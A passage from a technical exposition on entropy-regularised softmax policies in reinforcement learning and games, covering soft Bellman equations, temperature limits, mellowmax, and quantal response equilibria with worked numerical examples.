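So there is a trade-off between accuracy and smoothness. To guarantee a loss of at most δ, an agent can set τ = δ/log|A|, and the bound on total change then becomes log|A|/δ times the largest change in Q. Epasto and colleagues show that, with changes measured this way, no rule with the same guarantee can improve on softmax by more than a constant factor. For changes measured by Euclidean length, they construct a better rule, which is piecewise linear, has sensitivity of order 1/δ without the factor log|A|, and never picks an action more than δ below the best.

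Smoothness also matters when an agent estimates its Q-values from samples. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three actions and an opponent who plays each of two actions half the time. The payoffs are (0, 1, −2) against one of the opponent's actions and (0, −2, 1) against the other. The first action has the highest average payoff, 0, compared with −0.5 for each of the others. But an agent that best-responds to one sampled opponent action always picks the second or third action. A softmax response at τ = 1 gives the first action a probability of 0.26, which is still too low but no longer zero.

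### Softmax as choice under noise

An agent with no entropy bonus chooses actions with the same softmax probabilities if it always picks the action with the highest Q(a) + τG(a), where the G(a) are independent random errors with a Gumbel distribution. Under this distribution, G(a) is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

To see why this gives a softmax, define

T(a) = exp(−Q(a)/τ) × exp(−G(a))

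The action with the highest noisy value is the one with the smallest T(a). The Gumbel formula implies that exp(−G(a)) has an exponential distribution with rate 1, so T(a) has an exponential distribution with rate exp(Q(a)/τ). Among independent exponential variables, the chance that a given one is smallest is its rate divided by the total rate, which here is σ(a). The average of the highest noisy value is the soft value plus about 0.577τ.

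Economists call this logit choice and usually write it with the precision λ = 1/τ. Epasto and colleagues trace the rule in decision theory to Luce (1959) and its mathematical form to the Boltzmann distribution in physics. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) credit McKelvey and Palfrey with using logit responses to model players of limited rationality in games. From actions alone, an observer could not tell an agent that mixes to earn the entropy bonus from one that makes mistakes about its payoffs. The two agents would judge outcomes differently, because only the first values the entropy itself.

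### Staying close to a reference policy

Softmax depends on how one lists the actions. With Q = (1, 0.5, 0) and τ = 1, the third action has probability 0.19. If the list contains ten identical copies of it, the copies together have probability 0.70, although the agent's real options are the same.

One remedy is to replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀, so that the agent maximises

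Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The penalty is τ times the KL divergence of π from π₀. Splitting its logarithm turns the objective into the earlier one with Q(a) + τ log π₀(a) in place of Q(a). The solution is therefore a weighted softmax, with probabilities proportional to

π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

and the maximum is τ log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). A uniform reference policy gives the ordinary softmax again, with a maximum lower by τ log|A|. In the example with ten copies, a reference policy that gives 1/3 to each real option, and so 1/30 to each copy, restores the original probabilities.

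With a reference policy π₀, the bound on the loss becomes τ log(1/π₀(a*)), where a* is a best action. This is because always playing a* scores M − τ log(1/π₀(a*)), where M is the highest Q-value. The optimal policy scores at least as much, and its expected Q-value is at least its score because the penalty is never negative. If π₀ gives every best action zero probability, the bound is infinite, and the agent can't play a best action at any temperature.

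Learning algorithms often use the agent's current policy as the reference, to limit how far each update moves. Chi and colleagues describe an update that combines this penalty with the entropy bonus. If c is the weight on the penalty, the new probabilities are proportional to

π₀(a)^(c/(c+τ)) exp(Q(a)/(c+τ))

A large c keeps the new policy close to the old one, and c = 0 gives the ordinary softmax at once.

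### Tsallis entropy and the log-barrier

Shannon entropy keeps the optimum off the boundary because its slope with respect to a probability p grows like log(1/p) as p approaches zero. Other bonuses have different slopes there, and this decides how they treat bad actions. *Regularized Bayesian best response learning in finite games* (2021) compares Shannon entropy with two common alternatives. One is Tsallis entropy, a family with a parameter q:

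(1 − Σ π(a)^q) / (q − 1)

As q tends to 1, it becomes Shannon entropy. The other is the log-barrier, Σ log π(a), which falls to minus infinity at the boundary.

At q = 2, the Tsallis bonus is 1 − Σ π(a)², which matches the earlier quadratic penalty with c = 2τ up to a constant. The best response is the point of the simplex closest to Q/(2τ), as *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) notes for the squared-norm regulariser. Because the bonus's slope is finite at p = 0, a bad enough action gets zero probability. For Q = (1, 0.5, 0), the response is exactly the corner (1, 0, 0) at every τ up to 0.25. The response is continuous in Q but has kinks where an action's probability reaches zero.

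For q below 1, the slope is infinite at the boundary, so the optimum is interior again. With the log-barrier, the condition for a stationary point is Q(a) + τ/π(a) = ν, which gives

π(a) = τ / (ν − Q(a))

Here ν is the number above M that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) has the same formula at τ = 1. ν usually has no simple expression, but a computer can find it quickly because each probability falls as ν rises.

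The four responses to Q = (1, 0.5, 0) at τ = 0.1 are very different. The last column gives the approximate probability, at low temperatures, of an action that is g below a single best action:

| Bonus | Slope near p = 0 | Response | Loss in expected Q | Probability at gap g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 2 | finite | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shannon | log(1/p) | (0.993, 0.007, 0.00005) | 0.003 | exp(−g/τ) |
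| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | 1/√p | (0.964, 0.028, 0.008) | 0.022 | τ²/g² |
| Log-barrier | 1/p | (0.754, 0.158, 0.088) | 0.167 | τ/g |

Under the log-barrier, the worst action is about 2,000 times as likely as under Shannon entropy. The loss can also grow in proportion to the number of actions. Multiplying the stationarity condition by π(a) and summing over actions shows that ν exceeds the expected Q-value by |A|τ. Since ν is at least M + τ, the loss is at most (|A| − 1)τ, or 0.2 in this example.

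Gemp and colleagues use another version of Tsallis entropy, with 1 < q ≤ 2, and scale the bonus to the size of the payoffs. If all the Q-values are positive, the response is a power law, with each action's probability proportional to Q(a)^(1/(q−1)). Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves this response unchanged, while adding a large constant to every payoff makes it almost uniform. Softmax, by contrast, depends on the scale of the payoffs but is unaffected by adding a constant to all of them.

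*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) traces the log-barrier to the interior-point methods of Dikin and Karmarkar, which solve linear programmes by moving through the interior of the feasible set. The log-barrier puts heavy weight on poor actions, which can help an agent that sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes. Such an agent typically estimates an action's payoff by dividing the observed payoff by the action's probability, so its estimates for rare actions vary widely. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) uses the log-barrier in this setting because it limits the variation of every update, whereas Shannon entropy limits it only on average.

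## One agent facing fixed opponents: the soft Bellman equation and its limit

In the one-state problem the Q-values were fixed numbers. In a Markov game they depend on what the agent does later, and an agent that earns an entropy bonus in every state also has to count the bonuses still to come. Suppose again that the other agents keep their policies fixed, so that the agent faces a single-agent problem with averaged rewards r̄(s, a) and averaged transition probabilities P̄(s′ | s, a). Its best values then satisfy

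V_τ(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_τ(s, a)/τ)

Q_τ(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) V_τ(s′)

This is the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the Bellman optimality equation only in having the soft value where the maximum used to be. In each state the agent solves the one-state problem with Q_τ(s, a) as the given numbers, so its best policy is a softmax there:

π_τ(a | s) = exp((Q_τ(s, a) − V_τ(s))/τ)

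Q_τ leaves out the bonus for the current state and includes the discounted bonuses for all later ones.

Against the opponent who always plays rock, with γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 10. At τ = 1, the soft value of the one-round payoffs (0, 1, −1) is 1.41, and V_τ is ten times that, about 14.1, of which 5.8 is reward and 8.3 is entropy bonus. At τ = 0.1, V_τ exceeds 10 by less than 0.0001, and the agent earns 9.9995 in reward.

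### The limit of the values

Soft value iteration is value iteration with the soft Bellman equation. As before, two guesses for V_τ that differ by at most d in every state produce Q-values that differ by at most γd. The soft value never changes by more than the largest change in a Q-value, so the updated guesses also differ by at most γd. The soft operator is therefore a contraction with the same factor γ as the ordinary one, whatever the temperature, so it has exactly one fixed point. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for continuous states and actions too, provided the rewards are bounded.

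To compare the fixed point with the optimal values V⋆, let D be the largest amount by which V_τ exceeds V⋆ in any state. Then Q_τ exceeds Q⋆ by at most γD. The soft value adds at most τ log|A| to the maximum, so

D ≤ γD + τ log|A|

and D is at most τ log|A|/(1−γ). In the other direction, the soft value is never below the maximum and never falls when a Q-value rises, so soft value iteration that starts from V⋆ can only go up. Together,

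V⋆(s) ≤ V_τ(s) ≤ V⋆(s) + τ log|A|/(1−γ)

The upper limit is exact when the agent's choice of actions does not affect its expected reward. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, V⋆ is 0 and V_τ is 10τ log 3, or about 11τ.

As τ goes to 0, V_τ and Q_τ converge to V⋆ and Q⋆ in every state, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation. The policy π_τ also becomes optimal in the limit. Its reward and entropy bonuses add up to at least V⋆, and the bonuses total at most τ log|A|/(1−γ), so its reward falls short of V⋆ by no more than that.

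When a penalty for departing from a reference policy replaces the entropy bonus, the values approach the limit from below. Jhaveri and colleagues show that the values rise steadily as τ falls, and that the remaining error in the Q-values is at most γτ log(1/p)/(1−γ), where p is a lower bound on the probability that the reference policy gives to the best actions in any state.

### Which optimal policy the limit selects

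If several policies are optimal, convergence of the values does not determine which one the agent ends up with. Q_τ typically changes with τ by an amount proportional to τ, and the softmax divides by τ, so any difference this creates between tied actions still affects their probabilities as τ goes to zero. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write that the softmax policy approximates a uniform choice among the best actions as the temperature goes to zero. This is correct for fixed Q-values but need not hold when they change with τ.

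Suppose an agent first goes left or right for no reward, then picks one of two actions and the game ends. After going left, both actions earn 1. After going right, one earns 1 and the other earns 0. Left and right are equally good, since each leads to a reward of 1. But the agent can randomise freely after going left, which is worth an extra τ log 2, while after going right the bonus almost vanishes at low temperatures. With γ = 0.9, the difference between the two Q-values is about 0.9τ log 2, and the odds of going left approach

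exp(0.9τ log 2 / τ) = 2^0.9 ≈ 1.87

The probability of going left is 0.585 at τ = 1, 0.651 at τ = 0.1, and 0.651 in the limit.

Jhaveri and colleagues prove that in finite problems the policies always converge, and they identify the limit. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return and K(π) its expected discounted penalty over the whole trajectory. With a uniform reference policy, a low penalty means high entropy. Since π_τ maximises J − τK, comparing it with any optimal policy π⋆ gives

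0 ≤ J(π⋆) − J(π_τ) ≤ τ (K(π⋆) − K(π_τ))

So π_τ never has a larger penalty than any optimal policy. As τ goes to 0, its return approaches the optimum, so any limit must be an optimal policy with the smallest possible penalty. There is only one such policy, because K is strictly convex in the occupancy measure. Müller and Cayci (2024) derive the same policy by a different argument in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* and call it the generalised maximum entropy optimal policy.

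In the example, the limiting policy spreads probability over the three optimal action sequences, two of which begin by going left. Without discounting, each sequence would have probability exactly one third.

The effect can be much stronger when the free choices go on for longer. Jhaveri and colleagues show this in a problem with three states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and a uniform reference policy. They estimated the policies with soft Q-learning, which applies the soft Bellman update to sampled transitions. In one state both actions are optimal, yet as τ fell the estimated policy there settled on one of them and dropped the other. An exact solution would not drop it altogether, because the future penalties after the two actions can differ by at most 0.9 log 2/(1 − 0.9) = 9 log 2. The odds between them are therefore at most 2⁹, or 512 to 1, though for many purposes odds that high are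 equivalent to never choosing the second action.

### Using two temperatures

Jhaveri and colleagues get the uniform choice by computing the Q-values at one temperature and acting at a higher one, a method they call the temperature decoupling gambit. The agent solves the soft Bellman equation at temperature σ, then plays a softmax of Q_σ at temperature τ, where σ/τ goes to 0 as τ does (for example, σ = τ²). The error in the Q-values is at most proportional to σ, so the error divided by τ also goes to 0.

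In the left-or-right example, τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01 give odds of 2^0.09, so the probability of going left is 0.516 instead of 0.651. In the three-state problem, the estimated policy approached an equal choice in the state with the tie and agreed with the ordinary one in the other two states. In general, the limit is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions and rescaled. However, at any positive τ the policy is not optimal for the regularised problem. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to work out how low the temperatures must be for a given accuracy.

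It can matter which optimal policy the agent gets, because all of them have the same expected return but the spread of returns can be very different. In another of the paper's examples, at γ = 0.5, one action leads to a guaranteed return of 2 and another to a return of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Jhaveri and colleagues computed the distribution of returns at temperatures down to 10⁻⁹, once in 64-bit arithmetic and once in 32-bit. The two computations ended at different distributions with a single temperature, but both came close to the distribution for the uniform choice with two temperatures.

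Rounding error can explain this. For numbers around 2, 32-bit arithmetic makes errors of roughly 10⁻⁷. At τ = 10⁻⁹, an error of that size changes the odds between two tied actions by a factor of exp(100). In the two-temperature computation, the agent acted at a temperature of √(10⁻⁹), about 3 × 10⁻⁵, where the same error changes the odds by 0.3%.

The second scheme also makes it easier to control the agent through the reference policy. Jhaveri and colleagues imagine a designer who gives a controversial phrase a low probability in the reference policy so that a language model will avoid it unless it is needed. With two temperatures, the limiting policy uses the phrase only where it is optimal, and rarely if there are other optimal choices. With one temperature, the limiting policy may use it with high probability, for example if the agent can then follow the reference policy without penalty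 for the rest of the text.

### When the limit misses the optimum

With finitely many actions, a reference policy that gives all of them positive probability leads to the true optimum. With a continuum of actions it may not. In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns 1 if it picks exactly 1/2, and otherwise nothing. The reference policy is uniform. The soft value is then

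τ log ∫ exp(r(a)/τ) da = τ log 1 = 0

at every temperature, because a single point adds nothing to the integral. The limit is 0, although the best action earns 1.

In general, the values converge to the best return available when the agent ignores any set of actions to which the reference policy gives probability zero. Jhaveri and colleagues call a policy that achieves this return reference-optimal. They argue that common methods for continuous control can't be expected to do better, since a policy that samples from a smooth density will almost surely never pick the isolated point either. The problem does not arise if the optimal Q-values are continuous in the action and the reference policy covers the whole range. Convergence can still be slower than in the finite case. For the reward −(a − 1/2)², for instance, the gap shrinks like τ log(1/τ).

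### How fast the lost reward shrinks

The bound on the lost reward is proportional to τ, but in finite problems the actual loss eventually falls much faster. The rate depends on the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one in its state:

Δ = min [V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a)] over all s and a for which this is positive

Müller and Cayci prove that the loss shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), assuming that the agent visits every state with positive frequency. Their upper and lower bounds differ only by powers of 1/τ and constant factors, so the exponent cannot be improved.

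The bounds on the values already explain where the exponential comes from. Q_τ(s, a) is at most γτ log|A|/(1−γ) above Q⋆(s, a), and V_τ(s) is at least V⋆(s). Putting both into the formula for the policy gives

π_τ(a | s) ≤ |A|^(γ/(1−γ)) × exp(−(V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a))/τ)

The error in the Q-values is proportional to τ, so dividing by τ in the softmax turns it into a constant factor in each action's probability. Tied optimal actions differ only in this factor, so it determines their relative probabilities in the limit. A suboptimal action also has a value gap that stays fixed as τ falls, and dividing that gap by τ makes the action's probability shrink exponentially in 1/τ. The agent loses reward only through suboptimal actions, and at low temperatures those with the smallest gap, Δ, account for most of the loss.

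In the always-rock example Δ is 1. At τ = 0.1 the agent loses about 0.0005 in total, while the linear bound allows 1.1.

Müller and Cayci's own proof treats t = 1/τ as time. As the temperature falls from infinity, the regularised policies start at the reference policy and move according to

dπ(a | s)/dt = π(a | s) [Q(s, a; π) − V(s; π)]

where Q and V are ordinary values without any bonus. Actions that are better than the policy's average gain probability and the others lose it. The bracket comes within a constant times 1/t of its optimal value, so an action with gap g eventually loses probability at a relative rate close to g. Adding up the errors of order 1/t over time gives a multiple of log t, which is the source of the powers of 1/τ in their bounds.

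The same equation describes natural policy gradient ascent, a common learning method, in the limit of very small steps. An agent that starts at the reference policy and follows this equation using the reward alone, with no entropy bonus, passes through exactly the policies π_τ and ends at the same selected optimum.

If Δ is small compared with τ, the exponential is close to 1 and the linear bound is more useful. The exponential rate applies to the reward the agent earns, but V_τ, which includes the bonuses, approaches V⋆ only in proportion to τ when there are ties. The exponential rate also requires fixed opponents. At a mixed equilibrium, the agents respond to one another's randomness, and the bias in their policies is generally proportional to τ.

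### Averaging the Q-values instead

The soft value of a state equals the average Q-value under the agent's softmax policy, Σ σ(a) Q(a), plus an entropy term, τH(σ). SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the average alone if the agent explores with softmax probabilities. An update that uses this average as the value of the next state may not be a contraction, even at low temperatures, where the entropy term is small.

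The derivative of the average with respect to Q(a) is

σ(a) [1 + (Q(a) − Σ σ(b) Q(b))/τ]

which can be greater than 1 or less than 0. For the soft value it is just σ(a). At τ = 1, raising the first of the Q-values (2, 0) to 3 raises the average from 1.76 to 2.86, an increase of 1.10. The soft value goes up by only 0.92. A discount factor of 0.98 is not enough to bring 1.10 below 1.

A one-state problem shows the consequences. The agent can continue, which earns 0.2 and leads back to the same state, or stop, which earns 0 and ends the game. With γ = 0.98, the best policy is never to stop, and its value is 0.2/0.02 = 10. At τ = 1, the averaging update has three fixed points, at about 0.325, 2.85 and 9.98. The iteration converges to 0.325 from a starting guess of 0 and to 9.98 from a guess of 10. The middle fixed point is unstable. At 0.325, the policy stops 37% of the time in each round, which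 keeps the value of continuing low, and that low value in turn keeps the stopping probability at 37%. Soft value iteration has a single fixed point, at 10.002, and converges to it from any starting guess.

Littman's 1996 doctoral thesis showed that softmax averaging can increase distances. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2017) gave what they believed was the first published example with two fixed points. The example has two states, with γ = 0.98 and a temperature of about 0.06, and SARSA jumped between them without settling on either fixed point. They also ran the averaging update on 200 randomly generated problems. It failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on 8 of them and had more than one fixed point on 3.

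Their replacement, mellowmax, is

τ log [(1/|A|) Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)]

which is the soft value minus τ log|A|. This is also the maximum of the objective with a penalty for departing from the uniform policy, so the contraction proof above covers it. On the same 200 problems it had no failures. Asadi and Littman wanted a policy whose average Q-value equals the mellowmax value, and this turns out to be a softmax with a different temperature in each state, which the agent has to find numerically. For Q = (1, 0.5, 0) and τ = 1, mellowmax is 0.582, and the matching policy has a temperature of about 2. An agent that optimises the regularised return can skip this step and use the ordinary softmax at temperature τ. Jhaveri and colleagues and Belomestny and colleagues both work with the logarithmic form, and with a uniform reference policy the version in the former is exactly mellowmax.

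Two papers from 2019 gave the average some support. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, proved that even when the iteration does not converge, its Q-values stay within a bounded distance of the optimal ones. The operator in their title uses the average and is different from the soft Bellman operator, despite the similar name. When they replaced the maximum with the average in a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, the mean score rose in all six Atari games they tried. Mellowmax did better than the average in three of the games and worse in the other three. Song and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because the maximum of noisy estimates tends to be too high.

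Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, showed that the averaging update converges to the optimal values if the temperature goes to zero during the iteration. The average is at most τ log|A| below the maximum, so if step t uses temperature τₜ, the error satisfies

eₜ ≤ γ eₜ₋₁ + τₜ log|A|

Old errors shrink by a factor of γ at every step and the new ones go to zero, so the total error also goes to zero. At a fixed temperature, the same inequality only guarantees a final error of at most τ log|A|/(1−γ). In the stop-or-continue example this bound is 35, so it does not rule out the bad fixed point at 0.325. With τₜ = 1/t, an iteration that starts from 0 passes 0.325 at the fourth step and converges to 10.

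## All agents at once: equilibria of softmax best responses

With its opponents fixed, an agent that earns an entropy bonus has exactly one best policy. Once every agent responds this way, each agent's softmax depends on Q-values that the other agents' softmaxes determine, so the formulas have to hold together. In a game with one state and one round, the conditions are

πᵢ(a) = exp(Qᵢ(a; π₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(Qᵢ(b; π₋ᵢ)/τ) for every agent i and action a

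where Qᵢ(a; π₋ᵢ) is agent i's expected reward from action a when the others play π₋ᵢ, and the sum runs over agent i's actions b. A joint policy that satisfies these conditions is a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE). It is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each agent's payoff includes the bonus τH(πᵢ).

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modelled people rather than learning algorithms. Their players make mistakes, but make them less often when more payoff is at stake, and correctly anticipate how often the others will err. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give an example in which two players earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, one action earns 6 and the other earns 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player picks the less lucrative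 action 25% of the time. Subjects in an experiment picked it 37% of the time, and the quantal response equilibrium at τ = 2.5 predicts about 40%.

### The Markov version

In a Markov game, the softmax condition must hold in every state, with Qᵢ(s, a) in place of Qᵢ(a). If the agents receive the entropy bonus as part of their return, Q includes the discounted bonuses from later rounds, and each agent's values solve the soft Bellman equation with the other agents' policies held fixed. If the softmax instead models noisy choice, Q includes only rewards.

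The literature does not always distinguish the two. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran et al., 2026) simulates road traffic as a Markov game between imperfectly rational drivers. It defines the QRE with reward-only Q-values and states that the resulting softmax responses coincide with the optimal entropy-regularised policies. This is true in a one-round game but generally false when there are later rounds, as the earlier left-or-right problem shows. There, an agent that collects entropy bonuses goes left with probability 0.651 in the zero-temperature limit, because going left leaves it free to randomise afterwards. A noisy agent gets no bonus for randomising. If it goes right, it loses only an exponentially small amount of reward to later mistakes, so its probability of going left tends to 0.5.

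From here on, Q includes the bonuses unless the text says otherwise. The existence proof and the limit theorem below hold for both versions.

### Existence

For any joint policy π, let B(π) be the joint policy in which each agent i plays its softmax best response to π₋ᵢ. A QRE is a fixed point of B, so we need to show that B has one.

Agent i's averaged rewards and transition probabilities are sums of products of the other agents' probabilities, so they change continuously with π₋ᵢ. Its soft values also change continuously, because the soft Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ. If a change in π₋ᵢ moves the right side of the soft Bellman equation by at most e at the old solution, the new solution is at most e/(1−γ) away. The softmax is also continuous, so B is continuous. The joint policies form a product of simplices, which is closed, bounded and convex, and B maps this set into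 itself. By Brouwer's theorem, B has a fixed point. Every softmax probability is positive, so every QRE lies in the interior.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives this argument for a single round. Like the earlier Brouwer proofs for Nash equilibria, the argument does not show how to find a fixed point or how many there are.

### Every limit is a Nash equilibrium

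Take a sequence of temperatures that tends to 0 and a QRE at each of them. These joint policies all lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence converges to a limit π⋆, though the full sequence need not converge.

The one-agent bound on lost reward applies to each agent in a QRE, because each is playing its regularised best response to the others. Write Vᵢ⋆(s; π₋ᵢ) for the most that agent i could earn from state s against π₋ᵢ, without bonuses. Then

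0 ≤ Vᵢ⋆(s; π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; π) ≤ τ log|Aᵢ|/(1−γ)

for every agent and every state. Both values are continuous in the policies, so the inequality survives the passage to the limit, where its right side is 0. At π⋆, no agent can gain by deviating from any state, and π⋆ is a Markov perfect equilibrium. For noisy agents the same bound follows from the performance difference lemma. The softmax loses at most τ log|Aᵢ| in expected Q in any one state, and discounting multiplies this by at most 1/(1−γ).

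The inequality also shows how good an approximate equilibrium a QRE is at positive temperature. With γ = 0.9, five actions and τ = 0.01, no agent can gain more than 0.16 in total discounted reward by deviating.

Because the bound holds from every state, it also rules out empty threats. In the market-entry game, agent 2 earns 1 by sharing and −1 by fighting, so at τ = 0.1 its odds of fighting after entry are exp(−20), no matter how rarely entry occurs. The equilibrium that depends on the threat to fight therefore cannot be a limit of QREs.

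The limit therefore satisfies a set of coupled Bellman optimality equations, one for each agent and state. Agent i's equation is the same as it would be against fixed opponents who play π₋ᵢ⋆, except that π₋ᵢ⋆ is now unknown too. The policy πᵢ⋆ gives positive probability only to actions that attain the maximum in this equation. Where several of agent i's actions tie, the equation does not determine their probabilities, which must be chosen so that the other agents' equations hold. The whole system can have many solutions with different values, and the contraction argument applies only to each agent's equation separately.

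### Why the limit is not uniform over the best actions

Pham and colleagues also remark that, as the temperature τ goes to 0, each agent's policy in a QRE converges to the uniform distribution over its best actions, and that this recovers a Nash equilibrium. As for a single agent, the uniform limit would be right if the Q-values did not change with τ, but in a QRE they do, because the other agents' policies change with τ.

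Consider a zero-sum game with two actions per player. The row player receives 3 from the column player if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose the first action. The row player's Q-values are 3q and 1 − q, so its first action is better by 4q − 1. For the column player, the first action is better by 1 − 4p. Both players are indifferent only at p = q = 1/4, which is the unique Nash equilibrium.

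A uniform limit would be p = q = 1/2. But against q = 1/2, the row player earns 1.5 from its first action and 0.5 from its second, so it would stop mixing. The two halves of the remark therefore contradict each other in this game.

The QRE conditions are

log(p/(1−p)) = (4q − 1)/τ

log(q/(1−q)) = (1 − 4p)/τ

and solving them numerically gives:

| τ | p (row) | q (column) | Row's payoff gap, 4q − 1 | Gap divided by τ | Largest gain from deviating |
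|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.04 | 0.272 |
| 0.1 | 0.281 | 0.226 | −0.094 | −0.94 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.253 | 0.247 | −0.011 | −1.08 | 0.003 |
| limit | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |

To reach the Nash equilibrium, the row player must choose its second action three times as often as its first. A softmax agent does this only if the second action's expected payoff is τ log 3 higher. The column player creates this gap by choosing its own first action slightly less than a quarter of the time. As τ falls, the gap shrinks in proportion to τ, so the first action's payoff minus the second's, divided by τ, tends to −log 3 instead of 0, and the odds of the first action to the second stay at 1 to 3.

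This also gives the size of the bias. Setting 4q − 1 and 1 − 4p to about −τ log 3 gives

p ≈ 1/4 + 0.275τ and q ≈ 1/4 − 0.275τ

at low temperatures. The same calculation works for an example in Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, where the row player's payoffs are 2 and 1 for matching and −1 otherwise, and both players choose the first action with probability 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. It predicts 0.4 ± 0.081τ, and Garrido-Merchán's numerical solution at τ = 0.05 is 0.404 and 0.396.

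The row player's average payoff is less sensitive to τ than the policies are. In the first game it equals 3/4 + 4(p − 1/4)(q − 1/4), so its error is proportional to τ². At τ = 0.1 it is 0.747, compared with a Nash value of 0.75. An experimenter who tracks only average payoffs would therefore see convergence well before the policies have settled.

The linear bias is specific to mixed equilibria. If each agent has a single best action in the limit and every other action is worse by a fixed amount, the probability of a mistake shrinks exponentially in the inverse temperature, as it does for one agent against fixed opponents.

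### Which equilibria can be limits

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the limits of softmax equilibria as τ falls to zero are Nash equilibria, but don't include all of them. They also showed that in generic games, following the solutions as τ falls leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

*Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) identifies which Nash equilibria are limits of QREs in a game where three players each choose between two options and a player wins by being alone. If players 1 and 2 choose different options, player 3 cannot win and is indifferent, so any mix by player 3 gives a Nash equilibrium. Among the equilibria where player 3 plays both options with positive probability, only the equal mix is a limit of QREs. Players 1 and 2 have strict preferences in these equilibria, so their mistakes become exponentially rare as τ → 0. Player 3's payoff gap between the two options therefore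 vanishes even after division by τ, which makes the softmax probabilities equal in the limit.

The uniform rule happens to be right here, but in the same game it fails at the pure equilibria, where two players share an option and the third wins alone. Each loser is indifferent, because switching would only make the other loser the winner. Yet these equilibria are also limits of QREs in which each loser's probability of staying put tends to 1, because the payoff gap between staying and switching tends to 0 more slowly than τ does.

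Garrido-Merchán argues that softmax noise eliminates actions that are never better and sometimes worse than an alternative. In the example game, two agents both earn 1 unless the row agent plays a and the column agent plays d, in which case both earn 0. The row agent can guarantee 1 by playing b, and the column agent can do so by playing c. According to Garrido-Merchán, any exploration noise therefore pushes the agents towards the pair (b, c).

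The QREs of this game do not support that. At τ = 0.1 there is one in which the row agent plays a with probability 0.008 and the column agent plays d with probability 0.480. The column agent loses by playing d only when the row agent plays a, which rarely happens because d is so common. As τ goes to 0, the probability of d tends to one half. The game also has a QRE in which both risky actions have probability 0.163, and this one does approach (b, c). But it is unstable if the agents repeatedly replace their policies with softmax responses. A small difference between the two probabilities grows until one agent almost always plays safe and the other is nearly indifferent. So the limit of a sequence of QREs can keep an action that the agent has no good reason to play, although by the theorem playing it does not reduce the agent's payoff there.

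### One equilibrium at high temperatures, several at low ones

At high temperatures, every agent plays almost uniformly whatever the others do, which leaves little room for more than one solution. To make this precise, suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there is one round. Change the agents' policies so that the absolute changes in each agent's probabilities add up to at most d. The expected reward of any action of agent i then changes by at most (n−1)d/2, where n is the number of agents. By the softmax bound of Akbaş and colleagues, the probabilities in agent i's response change by at most (n−1)d/(2τ) in total. So B is a contraction whenever

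τ > (n−1)/2

In that case there is exactly one QRE, and repeated softmax responses converge to it.

A similar calculation works for Markov games in which each agent has the same number of actions in every state. An agent can always get the full entropy bonus by playing uniformly, so its soft values in two states never differ by more than 1/(1−γ). A change in the other agents' policies therefore shifts the right side of its Bellman equation by at most (n−1)d/(2(1−γ)), and its Q-values by at most 1/(1−γ) times that. B is a contraction if τ > (n−1)/(2(1−γ)²). With two agents and γ = 0.9, the condition is τ > 50. The Q-values in a state differ by at most 10, so at these temperatures no action is more than about 1.2 times as likely as another. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary.

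For two agents and one round, though, the threshold of 1/2 cannot be improved. Suppose that both agents earn 1 if they choose the same action out of two, and 0 otherwise. If the other agent chooses the first action with probability p, that action is better by 2p − 1. Writing m for 2p − 1, a QRE in which both agents use the same p satisfies

m = tanh(m/(2τ))

There are no other equilibria. The hyperbolic tangent is increasing, so if one agent had the larger m, the other agent's response would be even larger, which is a contradiction.

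Both sides of the equation are 0 at m = 0, so playing each action half the time is a QRE at every temperature. The slope of the right side at that point is 1/(2τ), and the curve flattens as m moves away from 0 in either direction. For τ ≥ 1/2 it therefore never meets the line again. For τ < 1/2 it starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once on each side, which adds two solutions:

| τ | Probability of the first action in each QRE |
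|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.38, 0.5, 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 |
| 0.25 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5, 0.99995 |

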